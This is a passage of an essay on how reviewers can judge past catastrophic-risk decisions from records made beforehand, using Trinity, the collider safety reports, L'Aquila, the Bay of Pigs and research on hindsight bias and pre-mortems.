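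The earliest firmly dated statement is in a letter Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi on 31 October 1945, three and a half months after the test. Anticipating questions about the hydrogen bomb, Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of its igniting the atmosphere. He added that he thought the first test had been riskier, because the physicists' conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". This is unusual in a retrospective account, since hindsight should have made Trinity look safer. But the comparison helped Teller argue for a new weapon, so it is weak evidence of what he had thought in July.

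Later accounts are more certain than the report. By the 1950s, according to a statement quoted in Time, Konopinski had proved that a thermonuclear reaction "could not spread under any circumstances", a much stronger claim than the last page of the report he signed. Bethe said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, "I didn't believe it from the first minute," and added that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Fischhoff found that people misremember their own forecasts in the direction of what happened, which is a reason to treat Bethe's account with caution but not to reject it, because he also had good grounds for growing more certain. By 1982 physicists had measured the cross-section, and a 1979 study by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood had concluded that nothing could make the Earth's atmosphere or oceans detonate. Knowing these results would have made it hard for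 Bethe to tell how sure he had been beforehand.

People's behaviour at the test site is some evidence of what they believed. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and people don't usually joke this way about something they seriously expect. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, recalled someone joking about it a few minutes before the explosion. When the flash lasted longer than Conant had expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited. So at least one well-informed observer had not entirely dismissed the idea, though a thought in the first second of a nuclear explosion is weak evidence of anyone's considered estimate.

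The official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), concludes that science and common sense had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. But its title page shows that it was written in 1946 and 1947, when LA-602 was available or soon would be, so it doesn't supply the missing record from before the test.

Under the fact standard, the physicists were right to think Trinity would not ignite the air. Under the belief standard, the recollections and jokes make it likely that most of them thought so at the time. LA-602 can still help with the evidence standard, even though it was written after the test. Its method for calculating reaction rates came from work that Teller and George Gamow did in 1938, and its key cross-section was a guess based on the size of the nucleus. Its argument does not rely on the bombs that had already gone off, so someone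 could have done much the same calculation in 1944 and reached much the same answer. If each input predates the decision, a later document can therefore show what the earlier evidence supported, but not whether anyone had done the work by then or how carefully.

### The "three in a million"

The only probability attached to Trinity's atmospheric risk comes from a 1959 feature in *The American Weekly*, for which the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of the bomb vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but the figure was slightly lower, "and the project continued".

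Buck was reporting, 14 years after the test, what Compton told her about a conversation from 1942, so her passage is not a contemporaneous record. It gives three in a million as the highest risk that Compton would accept, and puts the estimated risk itself at only "slightly less". It would be a remarkable coincidence if a nuclear physics calculation had landed just under a limit chosen on other grounds, and neither LA-602 nor any other known paper contains a calculation that produces a probability.

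When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe rejected it. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. In 1991 Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying because he had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. Someone with incomplete knowledge can still put a probability on whether a physical process can sustain itself, even though Bethe was right that under given conditions it either can or can't. The physicists of 1942 were uncertain about the cross-section and about what they might have overlooked. They could have expressed that uncertainty as a number, but no one has shown that they did.

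The figure has continued to change. Horgan's addendum gives Compton's number as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's three in one million. It is still linked to Compton's name, and in 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed that AI developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a very advanced AI. For a reviewer of Trinity, the number's history is mostly a warning that a precise probability looks as if it came from a record made at the time, and that people who read it in a summary seldom ask when it was first written down.

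### Bridgman's warning before Crossroads

For Crossroads, some documents were written before the tests. In March 1946, four months beforehand, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the plan to explode a bomb under water. Bridgman was an authority on matter at high pressure and won the Nobel Prize later that year, but he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He feared that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He wrote that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what happens far into new territory, and that to an outsider any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak.

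Bridgman was more worried about how the decision would look later than about the world ending, which he did not really expect. He thought that if the public found out scientists had cleared the tests on flimsy evidence, people might turn against science and suppress its freedom. He was asking, in effect, for reasons that would stand up to a later review even if nothing went wrong. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, on 13 March, but it isn't clear that this changed anything.

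Two days after that, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed Bethe's article "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?". Thousands of people could have checked its date and text before the underwater test on 25 July, which makes it a far better record for Crossroads than LA-602. Bridgman's letter may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their calculation. The timing fits, but nobody has shown that it did. If they were answering him and finished in August, their answer came three weeks after the explosion he had asked about.

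A fair review of Crossroads should include both Bridgman's letter and Bethe's article. A reviewer who read only the article would conclude that informed opinion was unanimous, while one who read only the letter might think that the organisers ignored an obvious danger. Bethe could answer the fear of a known reaction in water, but he could not answer the point about imagination with a calculation. LA-602 concedes something close to that point by allowing for a less simple mode of burning.

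### What a court asks of a record

Courts have long had to decide when to trust a document whose author does not testify. In American federal courts the starting point is the rule against hearsay, which generally bars a party from using a statement made outside the trial to prove that the statement is true. There is an exception for business records. Under Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may admit a record of an act, event, condition, opinion or diagnosis if:

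- someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time;
- an organisation kept it in the course of a regular activity, and made such records as a regular practice;
- a custodian or other qualified witness confirms this, or certifies it in writing; and
- the opposing party does not show that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

The rule covers opinions, so it can cover a risk estimate. It also requires the record to be routine as well as early. A routine record is more reliable than a special one because the organisation depends on it for its own work and staff write it whether or not anyone is going to complain.

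The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a case under an earlier statute. A train had hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts. Two days later the engine driver gave a signed statement to a railroad official and a representative of the state's utilities commission, and he died before the trial. The railroad wanted to use the statement in its defence and argued that taking such statements was part of its regular business. The court of appeals had called it "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". The Supreme Court agreed that the trial judge had been right to exclude the statement, because such reports were useful mainly "in litigating, not in railroading".

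The main defect in the driver's statement was that he knew about the crash and had every reason to show that he had driven carefully. The two-day delay mattered less, since two days is quick. A risk estimate written before the outcome can have the same defect if its author writes it chiefly to have something to show an inquiry. Ford's consent form may be partly of this kind, whereas a surgeon's working notes on how to get him through the operation serve mainly to guide the surgery.

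The hearsay rule also separates the belief standard from the evidence standard. If a hospital uses a written estimate of 8% to prove that the risk was 8%, the estimate is hearsay and the hospital needs an exception. If it uses the same estimate only to show that Ford had read the figure before he consented, the hearsay rule does not apply, because the figure doesn't have to be true. Another exception admits what people said about their state of mind at the time they were speaking, but generally not their memories of an earlier one. That exception could cover a note by Bethe from July 1945 saying he thought ignition impossible, but not his 1991 statement that he had been completely certain.

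### The minutes of the L'Aquila meeting

The legal test and premise 2 can lead to different conclusions, as they did in Italy in 2009. Small tremors had been shaking the Apennine city of L'Aquila for months when a group of scientists and officials from the national commission on major risks met there on 31 March to discuss them. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors charged seven of those at the meeting with manslaughter, alleging that they had falsely reassured the public. A court convicted all seven in 2012, and an appeal court acquitted the six scientists two years later.

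What the experts had said on 31 March was central to judging them, and the minutes were the obvious record of it. But those present reportedly completed and signed the minutes only after the earthquake six days later. If so, the minutes fail premise 2, because they were finished after the outcome. A court that wanted a record made "at or near the time" would be unlikely to object to a six-day gap, and most committees take longer.

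This matters even if everyone involved was honest. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, the head of Italy's institute of geophysics, said that a shock like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, although he could not absolutely rule it out. A secretary condensing an hour of talk before 6 April might have dropped that caveat as routine, but nobody would have dropped it afterwards. Knowing the outcome affected which sentences Fischhoff's students thought relevant, and anyone writing minutes constantly has to decide what is relevant. The minutes could therefore record Boschi's words accurately and still give a wrong idea of how much the caveat had mattered at the meeting.

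The case also has a record that nobody could revise, a television interview that Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, gave before the meeting began. He said that scientists saw no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. The recording establishes what he said and that he said it before the experts' discussion. It is good evidence of what the public heard, but it contains none of the experts' reasoning, so it is poor evidence of what the commission concluded.

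Handwritten notes, a draft attached to an email or a recording of the meeting would be better evidence than the signed text, if someone could show they had not changed since 31 March. The same applies whenever an organisation signs off its assessment after the event, as when an AI developer publishes a risk report some time after releasing the model. Reviewers tend to start from the official version because it is usually the clearest and most complete. To find out what people thought before the outcome, they have to compare it with the last version from that time.

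## What a record must state: the collider safety reports

A record can date from before the outcome and still be too vague to judge. Premise 3 is that the record states something definite. In July 1999 a London newspaper claimed that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth, and Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which had built the machine, issued a press release. Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999) quotes the laboratory's assurance that there was "no chance" of a disaster. The assurance gave readers nothing to check, even though it sounds definite. A laboratory that had calculated the risk at one in a trillion might have used the same words as one that had never calculated it.

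Over the next few months two groups of physicists published detailed calculations. It is hard to tell from their papers how likely they thought a disaster was, and one group changed its text after a critic converted its figures into probabilities.

### Three ways for a collider to end the world

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Physicists hoped it would produce a quark-gluon plasma, the state of matter that probably filled the early universe. Worry about its safety spread after *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes. Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist, replied that RHIC would not make any, but he mentioned another hypothetical danger, the strangelet. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the media kept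 asking. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then asked Wilczek and three colleagues to review every proposed disaster. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), considered three.

In the first, a collision makes a black hole that swallows the Earth. Busza and colleagues compared the strength of gravity in a collision with the strength needed to form a black hole. They deliberately overestimated the gravity by assuming that all the energy ended up in the smallest space available, and still got a ratio of 10⁻²². Like the safety factor in LA-602, this ratio compares two physical quantities and is not a probability.

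In the second scenario, empty space is not in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision tips it into a more stable one. The change would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Busza and colleagues admitted that theory alone could not give an unequivocal bound on this risk, so they turned to cosmic rays, fast nuclei that have been colliding in space for billions of years. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees had worked out how many such collisions happened close enough and long enough ago for their effects to have reached us. For iron nuclei at RHIC's energy, the number is about 10⁴⁷. For gold, which is much rarer, the same formula gives roughly 10³⁵, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions that RHIC would make in ten years.

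The third scenario takes up most of the report. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Some theorists had suggested that matter with many strange quarks, a heavier kind, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of this strange matter. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, absorb it, become negative again and attract another, until it had converted the whole planet. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an unusual but harmless atom. For RHIC to start the conversion, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the lump's most stable charge would have to be negative. Busza and colleagues thought each of these four conditions unlikely.

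An appendix on how collisions might make strangelets comes closest to giving a best estimate. One model, fitted to data from an older accelerator, predicted one positively charged strangelet, a harmless kind, per 10⁴³ collisions. Another predicted one per 2 × 10²⁷. Over ten years of RHIC, the expected number of these strangelets would be 2 × 10⁻³² at the first rate and 10⁻¹⁶ at the second, a difference of a factor of 5 × 10¹⁵. Busza and colleagues did not convert either number into a probability of disaster. They wrote that making a strangelet was so unlikely that its probability was hard to estimate.

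### The Moon as a detector

Busza and colleagues did not want to rely on theory alone, so they looked for a place where nature had already run the experiment. They chose the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays and has iron in its soil. Their argument went like this:

1. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If each had a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of making a dangerous strangelet, RHIC would make one on average.
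2. In five billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times.
3. At the same chance per collision, the Moon would have made about 5 × 10¹⁶ dangerous strangelets.
4. One would have been enough to destroy it. The Moon is still there, so the chance per collision must be far lower.

Readers can check these steps and catch an error because the report includes the inputs. The main text gives the rate of iron collisions on the Moon as 2 × 10¹³ a second, which would come to 3 × 10³⁰ collisions over five billion years. The report's total of 10²⁸ instead follows from a lower rate in the appendix.

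The argument is weakest on the speed of the strangelets. Two beams meet head-on at RHIC, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest, whereas on the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and any strangelet would fly into the soil and probably break up before stopping. Busza and colleagues allowed for this by supposing that as few as one in ten million survived, and worked out what remained of the argument in four cases. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent converted the first three results into bounds on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth in ten years.

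| Collisions on the Moon | Surviving strangelets there, if RHIC would make one | Bound for RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 5 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 0.1 | None |

The last row comes closest to RHIC's conditions, and in that case the Moon's survival proves nothing. Busza and colleagues preferred the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at low energies and thought iron was a reasonable stand-in for gold. But they wrote that the second and third cases also left "a comfortable margin of error". By Kent's conversion, the second case allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

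Even that bound may be too tight. It assumes one expected strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, but the Moon would then have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a danger of that size. A bound with 95% confidence would have to assume three expected strangelets, since e⁻³ is about 5%, and would therefore be weaker, at 3 in 10,000.

Kent guesses that the error came from treating evidence against a near-certain disaster as evidence of safety. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its survival is overwhelming evidence against that possibility. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the exponent would shrink by the same factor, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e⁻¹.

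### From the Moon to the stars

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, had seen the problem of speed. They worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They assumed the worst, which was that collisions make strangelets only almost at rest, only from very heavy nuclei and only at RHIC's energy or above. The Moon then gives no bound, so they used collisions between pairs of cosmic rays in open space, a few of which meet almost head-on. If *p* is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, their argument runs:

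1. Over ten billion years, such meetings would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so on average it would contain 10¹⁶ *p* strangelets.
3. A strangelet would blow up its star like a supernova. With 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, a galaxy would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ *p* of them this way each year.
4. Astronomers see about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again. So *p* is below 10⁻¹⁹.

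At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance of disaster is therefore less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten years. Dar and colleagues added a bound a hundred times weaker to cover the possibility that strangelets consume stars too slowly to cause supernovae.

This bound is stated explicitly, along with its assumptions, which is what a reviewer needs. The paper's most memorable line, "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", is less careful. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, and the Earth would have only a 37% chance of surviving that long. Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that this bound was a factor of 10⁸ below the value that RHIC's safety required, by which they meant one expected strangelet in ten years.

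Dar and colleagues were more cautious about ALICE, an experiment with lead nuclei that CERN was planning at 30 times RHIC's energy. The same argument gave ALICE a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller, and they suggested looking for better limits. They did not calculate the resulting risk, but applying that factor to their main bound gives up to 1 in 10,000 a year. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that CERN might have gained from a delay at its rival. CERN's physicists therefore had a motive to find fault with RHIC, but ALICE also gave them a motive not to.

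### How small is small enough?

To judge the bounds, Kent converted them to expected deaths by multiplying them by the world's population, about six billion. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ gives 120 expected deaths, and the weakest lunar bound in the revised Brookhaven report, 1 in 100,000, gives 60,000. Kent thinks it clear that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Risk analysts usually assume that societies dislike gambles and that a disaster killing *N* people is at least *N* times as bad as one death. On those assumptions, a gamble with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

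The figure of 120 assumes the highest risk the bound allows, so it is not a forecast. Kent stresses that a bound does not show what the actual risk is, which is exactly zero if current theory is right. His arithmetic tests only whether the bound is reassuring by itself, which would require us to be willing to go ahead even if the risk were as high as the bound allows. He deliberately leaves open whether the theoretical arguments were reassuring enough without the bound.

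Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three CERN authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, according to a *New Scientist* report that Kent quotes. He was right if he meant that nobody expected 120 deaths, but not if he meant that the size of a disaster is irrelevant to how small its probability should be. His paper offers no other test of when a bound is small enough.

Neither group had said what risk would be acceptable. Others proposed limits, mostly afterwards:

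| Basis for the limit | Acceptable risk of ending human life, per year |
|---|---|
| No greater than the risk from a giant asteroid | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Well below the asteroid risk (Calogero) | 10⁻¹² |
| Consistent with British rules on radioactive waste (Kent) | Far below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The same, counting future generations (Kent) | Far below 10⁻²² |

The third figure comes from a rule that operators should keep reducing a risk until it is below one in a million a year for the few people most exposed. Kent scaled this from about five deaths to six billion. The supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year is slightly above even the laxest of the four limits. People at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed that limit as a possible justification, but Kent does not think natural risks excuse avoidable ones. He writes that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would win little sympathy by pointing out that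 far more people die of natural causes.

Some of Kent's colleagues objected that he had counted the possible harm and ignored the benefits. He partly agrees, since basic research has a small chance of leading to something that saves many lives. But the laboratories had claimed that there was no risk worth mentioning, and anyone who appeals to the benefits is making a different claim, that the risk was worth taking.

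### What the Brookhaven authors changed

Busza and colleagues posted their report online in October 1999 and a revised version in May 2000. The Italian theoretical physicist Francesco Calogero compared the two in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001). He had led Pugwash, an association of scientists concerned with weapons and world affairs.

The first version ended by claiming to demonstrate that cosmic rays give "ample reassurance" against a strangelet disaster. The second version dropped this sentence and the claim of a comfortable margin of error. Its lunar bounds were about ten times tighter, but it no longer called them sufficient and declined to decide what level of risk was acceptable. It also conceded that unlikely enough assumptions could defeat both the lunar and supernova arguments. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to start a disaster in the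 laboratory but decay in space before any star swept it up. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) lists several such loopholes and notes that none of them weakens the theoretical case.

The revised report relies entirely on that theoretical case. Kent says this may be a defensible position but is not the one Brookhaven originally publicised. That is a little hard on the report's authors, who had already written in the first version that theory alone excluded any danger. They withdrew the claim that the cosmic-ray evidence would have been enough without the theory.

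A reviewer therefore has two records to choose from. As Kent understands it, the US government authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. The experiment began in the summer of 2000, a few weeks after the second version appeared. Both versions predate the outcome, but only the first can show what officials had available when they gave permission. The second is better evidence of what its authors were still willing to defend when the experiment began. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

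### Calogero's complaint

Calogero was not seriously worried about RHIC, but he was disturbed by a lack of candour among the physicists he had talked to, many of them friends, who seemed to care more about how their words would affect the public than about presenting the facts objectively. Dar and colleagues, for instance, had called RHIC safe for 500 million years. Calogero remarks that it would have been more correct, and perhaps less soothing, to say that their bound allowed for a catastrophe on a time scale of a hundred million years or so.

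Calogero understood why the scientists wanted to reassure the public. Careful scientists avoid absolute statements, but he thought only absolute statements would calm a frightened public, and he feared that public alarm could stop good research. The Brookhaven report had to both analyze the risk and reassure the public, so a reviewer has some of the same reason for caution as with the engine driver's statement in *Palmer v. Hoffman*. Calogero proposed appointing two teams, a blue team to assess the danger objectively and a red team to try in earnest to prove the experiment dangerous. He considered everything published up to then to be blue-team work.

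The physicists' best reply is in the revised Brookhaven report, where Busza and colleagues wrote that the far-fetched assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray bounds do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. A weak bound shows only that one line of evidence is exhausted, as Calogero himself says. Dar and colleagues had already observed that a critic can escape any argument by inventing a hypothesis. Their example, strangelets that stop growing just short of the Earth's mass, would require nature to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹.

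Other replies were weaker. Some physicists joked about the danger or wanted to leave the matter to physicists, although the same people thought biologists needed outside supervision when they manipulated genes. One eminent colleague proposed multiplying the upper limits on the risk from theory by the upper limit from cosmic rays, to get a much smaller number. Calogero compares this to drawing from a box with one black ball and one white. The chance of drawing black is one half, whether estimated from theory or from a long series of draws, and nobody would multiply the two estimates and conclude that it is a quarter.

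### CERN's verbal assurance

CERN reviewed the safety of its own larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in 2003 and again in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the safety argument about black holes changed. In 1999 physicists held that colliders of the time could not make black holes, but later work in string theory undermined the assumptions behind that claim. In 2003 a CERN group argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. By 2008 CERN's physicists were relying on a combination of several arguments.

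*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) notes that some cosmic rays hit the Earth's atmosphere with more energy than the LHC can produce. Cosmic rays have also been striking the Sun, neutron stars and white dwarfs for billions of years, and these bodies still exist. The review concludes from this that such collisions "cannot be dangerous". It adds that particle production at RHIC had fitted simple thermal models, in which strangelets are unlikely to form.

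"Cannot be dangerous" is a stronger claim than a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, but it is harder to hold anyone to, because a reader can't tell whether a physicist who put the risk at one in a billion could have signed it. John Ellis later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation, and *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports that people at CERN never doubted that the LHC was safe. Their confidence may have been justified, and a review can contain good arguments even if the reviewers knew the answer beforehand. But such a review gives little idea of what they would have had to find before they advised against switching on the collider.

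### A "fair chance"

Early in 1961 the CIA was preparing to land a force of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, evaluate the plan. They reported in February that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". In April about 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

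David Gray, the general who led the drafting, later said he had meant odds of about three to one against (some accounts give a 30% chance of success). A reader who took "fair" to mean "fairly good" would have thought the Chiefs were recommending the invasion, when Gray meant that it would probably fail. A reviewer cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the Chiefs misjudged the plan or gave a warning that nobody understood.

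Gray's explanation is not conclusive, because he gave it after the defeat, and hindsight may have affected his memory. The forecast's phrase "ultimate success" is also unclear, since it could mean holding a beach, starting an uprising or removing Castro. The Chiefs were assessing a landing near the town of Trinidad, but the planners moved it to the Bay of Pigs in March, and the Chiefs thought the new plan was less likely to work.

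The collider physicists also misdescribed their results, but Kent could prove it because they had published the numbers alongside their descriptions. Nobody can check "fair chance" this way, since it was written without a number.

### What the record should contain

These cases suggest eight things that a reviewer needs to find in a record:

- *The event.* Two people who disagree about the decision should still be able to agree on whether the event happened.
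- *A probability or a bound*, with a label saying which it is and what period it covers. Calogero would also separate the chance that dangerous strangelets exist, which better theory would turn into zero or one, from the chance that an experiment makes one if they do. Authors who can't honestly give a number should say so, since an invented one can outlive them, as Compton's three in a million did.
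- *The evidence*, including the assumptions that the answer depends on and, ideally, the chance that the argument itself is flawed.
- *The expected benefit.* A risk that would be reckless for a small gain may be sensible for a large one, as it was for Ellis and Ford.
- *The alternatives.* For RHIC these included more theoretical work and a cautious programme of preliminary experiments, which Kent thinks could have tightened the bounds considerably.
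- *Who bears the risk.* Ford risked his own life. RHIC's managers were answerable to American institutions, and Calogero asks whether it was fair that the rest of the world had no say.
- *The acceptable level of risk*, which someone should fix before seeing the estimate.
- *What would change the conclusion*, so that a reviewer can check whether anyone later found it.

The table applies the list to the three reports. For the CERN report, it covers only the abstract, which is all that most readers of a technical report read.

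| | Busza and colleagues, first version | Dar and colleagues | Ellis and colleagues, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Yes, three scenarios | Yes, strangelets only | Named but not described |
| Probability or bound | Verbal assurance, with figures that imply bounds | Explicit bound | Verbal assurance |
| Evidence | Detailed | Detailed | Outlined |
| Expected benefit | One aim mentioned, not weighed | No | No |
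| Alternatives | Only delay, which they reject | No | No |
| Who bears the risk | Not discussed | The whole planet, without discussion | Not discussed |
| Acceptable level | No | No | No |
| What would change the conclusion | Partly: conditions for danger | Partly: higher energies, odd strangelets | No |

None of the three gives a best estimate of the risk. The two papers from 1999 are strong on evidence, so a reviewer who applies the evidence standard can check whether it justified calling RHIC safe. They are weak on nearly everything about the decision to run it, unsurprisingly, since Marburger had asked for the safety arguments and not for a judgement of whether the experiment was worth the risk. The benefits and alternatives may be in other files, and a fair reviewer would look for them there.

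The lack of a stated limit on acceptable risk does more harm to a later review. Kent wanted people to agree on a limit well before any risky experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in it. Without one, reviewers have to choose a limit themselves after they know how the experiment ended. They might call a risk of one in a trillion reckless after a disaster, or a risk of one in 10,000 prudent after a quiet decade. Their verdict can therefore still depend on the outcome, even if every figure in the record was honest and its date is beyond dispute.

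## Pre-mortems and decision logs

Managers, committees and private individuals take most of their gambles without a safety report like the ones for the colliders. When somebody later asks what they expected, they usually answer from memory.

### Remembering a forecast

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested such memories using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, they asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible results, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly gave the students the same questionnaire and asked them to repeat their original figures. Students who had forgotten a figure were asked to give the one they would have given before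 the trip. They then marked which events they believed had happened.

In all, 119 students answered both times. For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students, leaving out ties, mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower ones, a result that could easily be due to chance.

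Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the median answers. On those lines, an original estimate of 30% was remembered as about 65% if the student thought the event had happened, and as about 26% if the student thought it had not. Ordinary forgetting explains part of these shifts, since it pulls extreme figures towards the middle whatever the outcome, but it would not produce two such different lines.

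More students showed hindsight bias after three to six months (84%, for events they thought had happened) than after two weeks (67%). Wolfgang Hell and colleagues point out in *Hindsight Bias* (1988) that the two delays involved different classes, one introductory and one advanced, so the difference may not be due to the longer delay.

The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. By their own account, 16% of the events they had originally rated at 5% happened, but hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% did. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who rated a risk at 30%, remembers rating it at 50%, and resolves to prepare better for 50% risks, which leaves that person unprepared again for the next 30% risk.

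Another 64 students had missed the first session and made no forecasts. When Fischhoff and Beyth asked them to reconstruct what they would have said, their answers leaned towards the outcome about as often as those of the students who had made forecasts. Writing down a forecast therefore did little to protect a student's memory of it, and the students would have had to reread their forecasts to benefit.

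The Center for the Study of Intelligence, a research centre inside the CIA, cites this experiment in a book for intelligence analysts and adds that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events. Hindsight bias has also replicated better than some other effects in this field. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found it again when the same people judged an outcome before and after learning it.

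Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs, in their review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), separate three beliefs that hindsight distorts: that I said it would happen, that it had to happen, and that I knew it would. A saved forecast directly contradicts only the first. The three can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), people's recalled expectations shifted towards the outcome by about 7 points, while they rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable. A manager could therefore read her own note of "30%", accept that she wrote it, and still feel that the failure had been inevitable.

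### How a pre-mortem works

A pre-mortem produces a different kind of record, a list of ways in which a plan could fail. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method because people who see a weakness in a plan are often reluctant to mention it. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
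3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those that would normally be impolitic.
4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has mentioned yet, and they go round until all the reasons are on a common list.
5. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

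In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting wrote during the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another session, an executive at a very large company attributed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project to a loss of interest after the chief executive retired. Few people would volunteer that in an ordinary planning meeting, where the chief executive might be present.

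Klein supports the method by citing 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that in their research, imagining that an event had already occurred increased people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Many sources repeat this claim, including *The premortem*, an online teaching chapter.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, varying separately whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. They then counted and classified the reasons. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, for events they were told to treat as certain, while placing the event in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers didn't compare the reasons with the events' real causes, so the study can't show that anyone got better at finding correct reasons. It does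 support having the leader of a pre-mortem say that the project *has* failed rather than that it might, but it doesn't establish how many of the extra reasons are useful.

### What the trials found

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, gave 178 students a plan for dealing with an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Each student evaluated the plan in one of five ways, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and no special method. Confidence in the plan fell most among those who did the pre-mortem.

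Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. They often are, but the trial had no outcome to check the students' confidence against, because nobody carried out the plan. If the plan was good, the pre-mortem made their judgement of it worse. Klein was also testing his own invention, so trials by other people would be useful.

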